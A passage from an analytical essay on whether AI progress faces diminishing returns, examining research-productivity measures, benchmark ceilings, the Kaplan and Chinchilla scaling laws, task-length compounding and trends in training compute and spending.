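All of these results depend on measuring progress in percentages. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong granted that ideas were getting harder to find on this definition, but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?" An OECD chapter uses American corn to illustrate the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, total agricultural research stayed roughly constant, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. Their annual growth rate therefore fell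 from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, but didn't fall when measured by added bushels. The table above shows steeper declines for corn because it counts only research aimed at raising corn yields, and that research grew.

The contrast is even starker for chips. Their density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, rising about three million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. In absolute terms, the average researcher added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year at the end of the period as at the start. The conclusion reverses for the same reason that Christensen's chart of disk drives bent upwards.

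There are two good arguments for using percentages. The first is that living standards have historically grown by a roughly steady percentage, and the models that Bloom and colleagues tested were meant to explain that growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The second argument is that absolute gains depend on the choice of measure. If the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the absolute gains get larger, at 1, 2 and 4. But the same progress takes the space per transistor from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, so the absolute gains get smaller. An engineer could show either accelerating or slowing progress by choosing between these measures, whereas the growth rates are the same size in both.

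This second argument works for quantities such as density and cost, which can rise or fall by the same percentage repeatedly, but not for an exam score, which starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 75% has raised its score by half and halved its errors, and neither percentage is clearly the right measure of its progress. This makes the method much harder to apply to AI.

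### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer a shortage of ideas from the relation between research and growth. This assumes that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to represent ideas, so they can separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth. They linked American patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which include many small and unlisted companies that earlier studies missed.

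They found no general decline in the step from research to ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded companies, which may explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. But even among those companies, two measures of patent quality rose relative to spending. These were citations from other firms and the number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs sharply from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

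Fort and colleagues also estimated how many more patents a given firm obtains when it spends more on research. Between 1977 and 2016, the *elasticity*, or percentage rise in patents for each 1% rise in spending, increased from 0.26 to 0.48. A firm that doubled its research spending would have gained about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. These estimates don't show that the spending caused the patents. Taken at face value, they mean that a firm has diminishing returns at any given time, since doubling its spending less than doubles its patents, but that a doubling now brings a larger percentage increase in patents than it used to.

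The weakness appears in the step from ideas to growth. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. But the growth left over after accounting for a firm's own patents fell, especially after 2002. Regulation, market structure or other economy-wide changes could be responsible.

How firmly this overturns the earlier conclusion depends on how well patents measure new ideas. Firms keep many ideas secret, and patents differ greatly in value. Fort and colleagues argue that if patent quality had fallen, the link between patents and growth would have weakened, but it stayed strong. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. If so, a new patent might help its owner as much as ever but help the rest of the economy less, and ideas with wide benefits could still be getting harder to find.

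The choice of price adjustment doesn't explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices rather than graduates' wages. Wages generally rise faster than prices over long periods, so adjusting for wages would show research effort growing more slowly and patents per unit of effort rising even more.

They also criticise the estimates of β. Bloom and colleagues calculate a separate β for each industry from its own trends, so the function can fit any steady history. Like Rescher's logarithm, it may summarise the past correctly without explaining it. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the explanation rather than to the measured trends. Sustaining Moore's law did take far more research in 2014 than in 1971, and the distinction between ideas and growth largely doesn't affect this result, because output is measured by the density of the chips themselves.

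### Research productivity in machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu applied the method to machine learning in a 2020 dissertation. Across 93 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, he found that research productivity was falling by 4% to 26% a year. It would halve in 17 years at the lower rate and in just over two years at the higher rate. The dissertation is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before ChatGPT and the largest increases in AI spending. The number of AI researchers was also growing quickly, which would have lowered measured productivity even if the field had plenty of ideas left.

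*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for indirect signs in academic papers. If researchers have to learn more before they can contribute something new, they should specialise and work in larger teams, and their papers should cite more earlier work. Both team size and references per paper rose in AI between 1983 and 2023. But this is weak evidence, because larger experiments also need larger teams, and online search has made it easier to find papers to cite.

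Any single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because its scores have a maximum. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that models quickly approached the maximum on many benchmarks, and that gains often came in unexpected bursts.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) tried to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks, much as a stock market index combines many companies. Their Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index uses 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. It rises when a model sets a new record on an existing test and when researchers introduce a new test, so it has no fixed ceiling. The index has doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, a growth rate of roughly 26% to 32% a year.

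However, the index may be growing partly because the field is growing, since more researchers will produce more tests and the index gives more weight to tests that attract more contributions. In that case, the index overstates progress, and dividing it by the number of researchers would understate how far research productivity has fallen.

Douglas and Verstyuk relate output to two inputs, computing capacity K and the number of researchers L:

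Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8.

Here Y is the output of AI research, and A is a productivity factor rather than the level of technology. With the other input held fixed, doubling computing capacity raises output by about 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 74%. Computing capacity has doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute this 5-to-1 ratio to computing's exponent of 0.2, which means capacity must double five times for output to double. But this explanation works only if the number of researchers did not grow, and researchers have four times the weight of computing in the formula.

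Douglas and Verstyuk also took the exponents from the share of income that American research companies pay to their staff, about 80%, rather than from data on AI. That share equals the exponent on labour if the market is competitive and doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, and they assume both. The second assumption rules out diminishing returns to research as a whole unless the factor A falls over time, so the formula's reasonable fit to the data is little evidence of whether ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

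Their benchmark index grew faster than the formula predicts. One explanation they offer is that AI's share of the world's computing capacity, which they had assumed to be constant, was growing. Revenue at Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If effort grew that much faster than their data show, research productivity also fell faster, because the same steady growth in the index took more effort.

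### A chart of spending and test scores

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a simpler comparison, charting annual research spending against yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Spending rises from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains shrink from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that returns to research are diminishing and that AI progress comes from growing human-controlled budgets, not from AI systems improving themselves.

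Much of that decline would have occurred even if the models had kept improving at the same pace, because MMLU has the same ceiling as MMLU-Pro. Suppose each year's best model doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Year | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
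| 4 | 16 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The model improves by the same factor every year, but its yearly gain in points falls by more than four-fifths.

The gains in El Louadi's chart match differences between published scores. The 16.1-point gain equals the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3 (43.9%) and DeepMind's Gopher (60.0%), and the 3.6-point gain equals the gap between two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o (88.7%) and o1 (92.3%). If the chart is based on these scores, measuring the same gains in other ways gives very different results.

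| Measure of the gain | GPT-3 to Gopher | GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Share of wrong answers eliminated | 29% | 32% |
| Increase in right answers per wrong answer | 1.92-fold | 1.53-fold |

The later gain is 78% smaller than the earlier one in percentage points, but slightly larger as a share of errors eliminated. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose 35% less in the later gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some MMLU questions have incorrect answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. If the practical maximum were 95%, o1 would have gained more than half of the points still available after GPT-4o.

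The spending figures also have problems. El Louadi compiled them from several sources, including PitchBook and CB Insights, which are best known for tracking investment in private companies. The amount invested in AI companies is not the same as what those companies spend on research, and a change of source from one year to the next can look like a change in spending. Much AI research is also unrelated to answering exam questions.

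Even if the spending figures are right, the size of the decline depends heavily on the measure. With the 2021 gain divided by $52 billion and the 2025 gain by $250 billion, points gained per dollar fell about 21-fold. The share of errors eliminated per dollar fell only about fourfold, and the gain per dollar in the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers fell about sevenfold. Spending rose almost fivefold, so most of the decline that remains after allowing for the test's ceiling comes from dividing by a larger budget, as it did for chips.

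## Reading the returns off a neural scaling law

Researchers can measure returns more cleanly in deep learning than from exam scores and research budgets, because they can train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of compute and record the loss each time. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such results that gives loss as a function of compute, data or model size. It measures the return to one kind of effort, training compute, while the methods stay the same.

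### How researchers measure a scaling law

A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, most of which are weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training compute is therefore roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The same compute can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot.

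To find the best split of compute between model size and training data, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased, then rose. The smallest models had too little capacity, and the largest used up the budget before they had trained on enough data. The model with the lowest loss at a given budget is *compute-optimal*, and a curve through these models' losses gives the lowest loss achievable at each budget. Researchers then extend the curve to larger runs. They can check it by fitting it to smaller models and seeing whether it predicts the loss of some of their biggest ones.

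### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The first of these laws to guide the industry came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The network's shape had little effect on loss, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold. But loss followed a power law in each of three inputs, as long as the other two were plentiful.

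| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | 1,500-fold |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 1,000,000-fold |

The last figure is 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of the range they tested, but noted that performance "must flatten out eventually" because loss cannot fall below zero.

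They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a model should grow 5.5-fold and its training text only 1.8-fold. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice. After training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, they concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

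Their formula for loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the *irreducible loss*, which scaling can't remove. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of text, since even the best possible predictor would sometimes get the next word wrong. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Together they make up the *reducible loss*.

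If developers always split compute in the best way, the two penalties shrink at the same rate. As Lu shows, the formula then simplifies to

L = E + K × C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β),

where K is a constant. Reducible loss therefore follows a power law in compute with exponent κ.

DeepMind's original numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which the DeepMind team confirmed. One sign of the problem was that the reported margin of error was too narrow. Justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

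| Fit | E | α | β | κ | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49-fold |

Even the corrected figure is approximate, since moving both exponents up or down by one standard error changes it to about 40 or 60. The advice to grow models and data together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

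The 2020 law made returns look so much worse partly because halving the whole loss is a different task from halving the reducible part. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) showed how much the method of measurement mattered. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results for models as small as Kaplan's. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, and fitted a power law without E. This gave a compute exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that they take as Kaplan's estimate, so the two laws can describe much the same technology.

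### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks why anyone found the 2020 results from Kaplan and colleagues encouraging. Their charts plot loss against compute, data and parameters, and in each one a straight line descends from one corner to the opposite one. Ord points out that the axes had been cropped and stretched to produce this effect. The horizontal axes cover many powers of ten, while the vertical axes cover about half of one. A technology that needed only four times the compute to halve its loss would have produced the same picture, so readers have to judge returns from the numbers on the axes rather than the slope of the line. Loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a million-fold.

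Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by loss. On this measure, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, but the powers they encounter are rarely above three.

He is right about the axes, but the 20th power depends on the choice of measure, so no single exponent describes how badly deep learning scales. Loss is a logarithm, so halving it can change the predictions a lot. At a loss of 6, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400. At a loss of 3, the probability is about 1 in 20. The same million-fold increase in compute that doubled accuracy by Ord's measure raised this probability 20-fold, which is still a poor return per unit of compute.

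Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Under either Chinchilla fit, a 70-fold increase cuts reducible loss roughly in half. Users noticed a big improvement each time, so halving the reducible loss seems to make a large difference, though better methods also contributed to both improvements.

### How much of the bend comes from the irreducible loss

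Ord argues from the Chinchilla results that the compute required to lower the loss grows even faster than a power law would predict. A power law would be a straight line on DeepMind's chart, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, but the curve of lowest loss becomes shallower.

The corrected formula allows a check. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, it becomes L = 1.817 + 2,708 × C^(−0.1783), which gives these losses for compute-optimal models:

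| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Fall from the hundredfold increase | Reducible loss | Fall from the hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | – | 1.67 | – |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 27% | 0.74 | 56% |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 16% | 0.32 | 56% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 8% | 0.14 | 56% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 4% | 0.06 | 56% |

Total loss bends strongly, while reducible loss falls by the same percentage every time. In the formula, all of the bend comes from the constant E by construction, so it matters how well the formula fits the actual training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found that its errors cluster tightly around zero, so other factors can explain little of the bend. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reanalysed the same data with a flexible method that does not assume the Chinchilla formula. They still found a power law plus a constant, with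 an exponent of 0.16. They argue that loss should curve on a log-log plot, and that fitting a straight line can make exponents look less than half their true size.

Ord's description of total loss is therefore correct, and he could have made a stronger claim. The smallest model in the table has a loss of 3.49. Half of that is about 1.75, which is below the floor of 1.82, so under this formula no amount of compute could halve the model's loss. Such a floor isn't a failure of the technology, since even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.69 per toss that no investment can reduce.

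Total loss falls faster under the corrected Chinchilla law than under the Kaplan law up to about 10²⁰ operations, and more slowly after that. GPT-3 was trained with 3 × 10²³ operations, already far into the slower range.

### Why a power law has no knee

On ordinary axes, a pure power law looks like a curve with a steep part, a bend or "knee", and a flat part, but the knee comes from the choice of axes. Sceptics often picture such a curve and say that deep learning has reached the flat part.

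On a chart of reducible loss from 1 to 100 units of compute, using the corrected exponent of 0.178, half of the fall is over by about 6 units and the rest of the curve looks almost flat. A chart of the same law from 100 to 10,000 units, with its axes rescaled to fit, has exactly the same shape. Half of its fall is over by about 630 units. Someone looking at the first chart would think progress was nearly finished after 6 units, even though the second chart shows rapid progress starting at 100.

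The law looks the same at every scale because multiplying compute by 100 always multiplies reducible loss by 0.44. The gain per added unit shrinks 15-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, whether from 1 to 10 units or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Returns diminish from the first unit, so there is no particular point where the curve starts to flatten. If "flat" means that an extra unit of compute achieves very little, the curve was already flat long before ChatGPT.

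Unlike a power law, an exponential law would have a real knee. If each added unit of compute removed a fixed share of the remaining reducible loss, loss would fall exponentially towards its floor, and past a certain scale almost nothing would be left to gain. Barkeshli and colleagues compared exponential curves with power laws, using model size or data as the input. In all but one case, the power law's mean squared error was at least five times smaller, and often 50 to 100 times smaller. They found power laws even in models trained on random walks through random networks, where the data contained no power laws, which suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to human language. But their models were small, so the result can't rule out a change at much larger scales.

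### What flattening could mean

A power law has no flat part, so a claim that deep learning has flattened has to mean something more specific. It could mean that models are approaching the irreducible loss. At 10²⁶ operations, the corrected formula gives a reducible loss of only 0.06, about 3% of the total loss. Each doubling of compute would still remove 12% of the remaining reducible loss, but the total loss would barely fall.

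But nobody knows the floor precisely enough. For the same 10²⁶ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit predicts a total loss of 1.79, which is below the corrected fit's floor. Both fits also describe the methods and training text of 2022. The fitted floor can depend on the kind of model too. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated a floor of 2.80 for small networks that process only 100 tokens at a time, and a model that could use more context would probably reach a lower loss on the same text.

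Developers could also run out of data. Under the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about nine times as much text. If Chinchilla's developers had been limited to its 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.075 however large they made the model, and the effective floor would have risen from 1.82 to 1.89.

A model can train on the same text several times, but repeated text is worth less than new text. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted a standard scaling law to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on data that included repeats, and extended it to models with 7 billion. The law predicted lower losses than the larger models achieved, and the error grew with compute. Returns therefore do flatten, with each doubling of compute bringing less than the earlier trend implied, but the flattening is predictable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*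 (2026) fits a law that allows for repetition and tests it on models 2 to 20 times larger than those used in the fit, with up to 64 passes through the data. The typical error in loss was about 8%, compared with 5% for the models in the fit. Models with the same loss also did about equally well on tests of ability, whether they had learned from repeated or paraphrased text.

The remaining possibility is a *break in the fitted law*, where loss stops following the old formula even though data is plentiful and loss is still far above its floor. Researchers can look for one by checking the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted loss. Residuals scatter around zero if the law still holds, but if returns have fallen, measured loss exceeds the prediction by a growing amount as compute increases. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking for such trends before using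 a fit to plan a large run, because uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends.

Such a break would be hard to detect. If the compute exponent dropped from 0.178 to 0.15 at 10²⁴ operations, total loss after another tenfold increase in compute would be 1.918 instead of 1.912, a difference of 0.006, or 0.3%. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor alone has a standard error of 0.03, about five times that gap.

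Predictions can also fail because of the formula rather than the technology. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts the larger runs badly when fitted only to the smaller ones, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) traces similar failures to the assumption that the penalties for limited model size and limited data are independent. A model that performs worse than predicted is therefore weak evidence of a break unless the formula used has a good forecasting record. Breaks can also be favourable, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses how some new methods steepen the slope.

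### When small gains are worth a lot

Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its technical scores. One way this could happen is through long tasks, where small errors add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a simple model. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the AI gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the AI completes half the time:

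H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Gain in accuracy | Task length at 50% success (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 steps |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. A company that looked only at the single-step test could decide that further investment was pointless just as its product went from doing an hour's work to doing a day's.

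The model assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the AI never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the language model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

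To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors this record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Reasoning does, however, add to the cost of each answer.

Larger models still managed considerably longer tasks, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. Each model family had at most four sizes, so this evidence is suggestive at best. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could complete in one turn with 80% success. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900, a difference in error rate of 0.04 percentage points. Adding up numbers is much simpler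 than real work, where an agent has to choose its own steps and can often fix its mistakes.

Compounding makes small gains more valuable, but returns to compute still diminish. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Alex Fogelson and colleagues argue that the error rate on a task should be roughly proportional to reducible loss if errors on different tokens are independent. Doubling the task length would then take 49 to 88 times as much compute, and raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would take roughly 400,000 to 3 million times as much.

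That is far too slow to explain recent progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this relation implies that the tasks AI can complete get only about 30% longer each year. The research organisation METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year. Either the error rate on such tasks falls much faster than loss does, or most of the gain came from something other than larger training runs, such as reinforcement learning.

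### Whether large budgets keep their lead

The value of extra compute also depends on what a smaller budget can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. In their model, loss follows the original Chinchilla law.

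With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both developers approach the same floor. But by the twentieth year, the larger developer would be spending about $114 trillion on a training run, roughly as much as the world economy produces in a year, so the near equality is more a property of the formula than a forecast. After ten years, when the larger developer is spending a more plausible $338 million, its lead is still almost half its peak.

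The evidence from real models is mixed. Commercial models with a low price per token had been catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on text they generate themselves, since these may not be approaching a fixed distribution of human writing.

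A small gap in loss can also be easy to detect. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, an ideal observer would need about 27 tokens to be 95% sure which of two models predicted text better if their losses differed by 0.1, and about 265 tokens, less than a page of text, if they differed by 0.01.

Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes Gundlach, later proved that whether the two developers converge depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between them always closes eventually, because developers on the same curve approach the same limit. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. If performance grows with log C, for instance, the gap widens forever. The proof for measures without a limit also requires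 growth to be reasonably smooth.

Whether two models are converging can depend on the measure. In Gundlach and colleagues' scenario, the gap in loss has almost disappeared after twenty years. But if task length is inversely proportional to reducible loss, the larger developer's model can handle tasks 7 times as long as its rival's after ten years and 52 times as long after twenty.

The measure that matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe one programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Once both models are right nearly every time, the more expensive one adds little for this programmer. Another programmer wants to hand over the longest possible project, and will always prefer the larger model. In chess, ordinary smartphones can beat the world champion, so a supercomputer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, though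 it might help against other chess programs.

### The "scaling wall" on MMLU-Pro

This result helps judge *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, in which the engineer Hemant Shukla argues that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI. His fitted curve for MMLU-Pro reaches 90% at 10²⁵ operations and levels off near 95%. Around 10²⁵ operations, the curve rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The rate falls to about 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

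As with MMLU, the limit on scores would produce this shape even if models kept improving steadily. To show that the technology had flattened, he would need a measure without a ceiling, or evidence that error rates were falling more slowly than before.

The fit is also fragile. Shukla anchored an S-shaped curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Two points can't determine the height, steepness and position of such a curve, so its ceiling comes largely from his assumptions. He also took 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, when it is their exponent for model size. The compute exponent is 0.155 in their fit and 0.178 in the corrected one, both below the range of 0.26 to 0.42 that he allowed for uncertainty.

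Even taken at face value, Shukla's curve doesn't look much like a wall. He estimates that raising accuracy from 90% to 95%, which halves the share of wrong answers, takes 5.6 times the compute. Halving reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times the compute. His curve probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer models also had better methods and data, but on this measure it shows errors falling much faster than the scaling law alone would suggest.

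## Dividing AI progress between spending, cheaper chips and better methods

A scaling law holds methods fixed, but developers constantly change their methods while spending more and buying better chips. Researchers have to divide the gains among these three causes to find out how much of AI's progress depends on spending.

### Spending and chip prices

Training compute grows when developers spend more on a training run or when each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, gave these growth rates in November 2026:

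| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 2.32 |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 1.81 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.58 |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in *price-performance*, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, should give the growth in training compute. It nearly does, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. When factors multiply, their doublings add up, so analysts usually divide the credit by doublings. Spending supplied 1.81 of the 2.38 doublings, or about 76% of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation supplied the other 24%.

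The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend covers only chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI calculated price-performance by dividing the peak computing power of each quarter's chips by their inflation-adjusted cost. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth in price-performance is 36% to 66%, which would put spending's share of a fivefold rise in compute between 69% and 81%.

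Price-performance also improved unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Spending would account for 96% of a fivefold annual rise in compute at the slower rate, and 57% at the faster rate.

Developers can use extra money to rent more chips or to run them longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because one that took several years would produce a model built with outdated chips and methods.

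### Capital spending, laboratory compute and training runs

"AI spending" can refer to several inputs that grow at different rates. The largest is capital spending on chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that this will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Much of this money has little to do with frontier models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest served smaller developers, other kinds of AI, and services such as Instagram's feed recommendations.

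A laboratory's total compute is a narrower measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of this capacity to run finished models for users and half for research and development. Research took a larger share in 2024, but most of that share went to experiments, not final training runs.

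The input in a scaling law is the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That was between a tenth and a quarter of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold a year |
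| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold a year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold a year |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 |

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Measuring effort by capital spending would greatly underestimate how fast the effort behind frontier models has grown.

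Training compute and spending on research compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's improvement therefore came entirely from better methods if we count only training compute, but it was another product of a growing budget if we count research spending.

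### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

The fivefold trend is an average since 2020, and public evidence doesn't show that frontier training runs kept up with it in 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3 was the first known model to use more than 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. Fivefold yearly growth from July 2025 would have taken the record to about 3 × 10²⁷ by then.

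This may reflect secrecy as much as a slowdown. Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so a larger run could have gone unrecorded. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 also suggests that large runs may have resumed.

The evidence for a pause in 2025 is stronger. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, explains that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Developers had also found that refining a model after pre-training could bring similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

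Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, larger training runs can't explain most of that year's progress. Laboratories still increased their budgets during that year, but they put more of the money into things other than larger training runs.

### Effective compute

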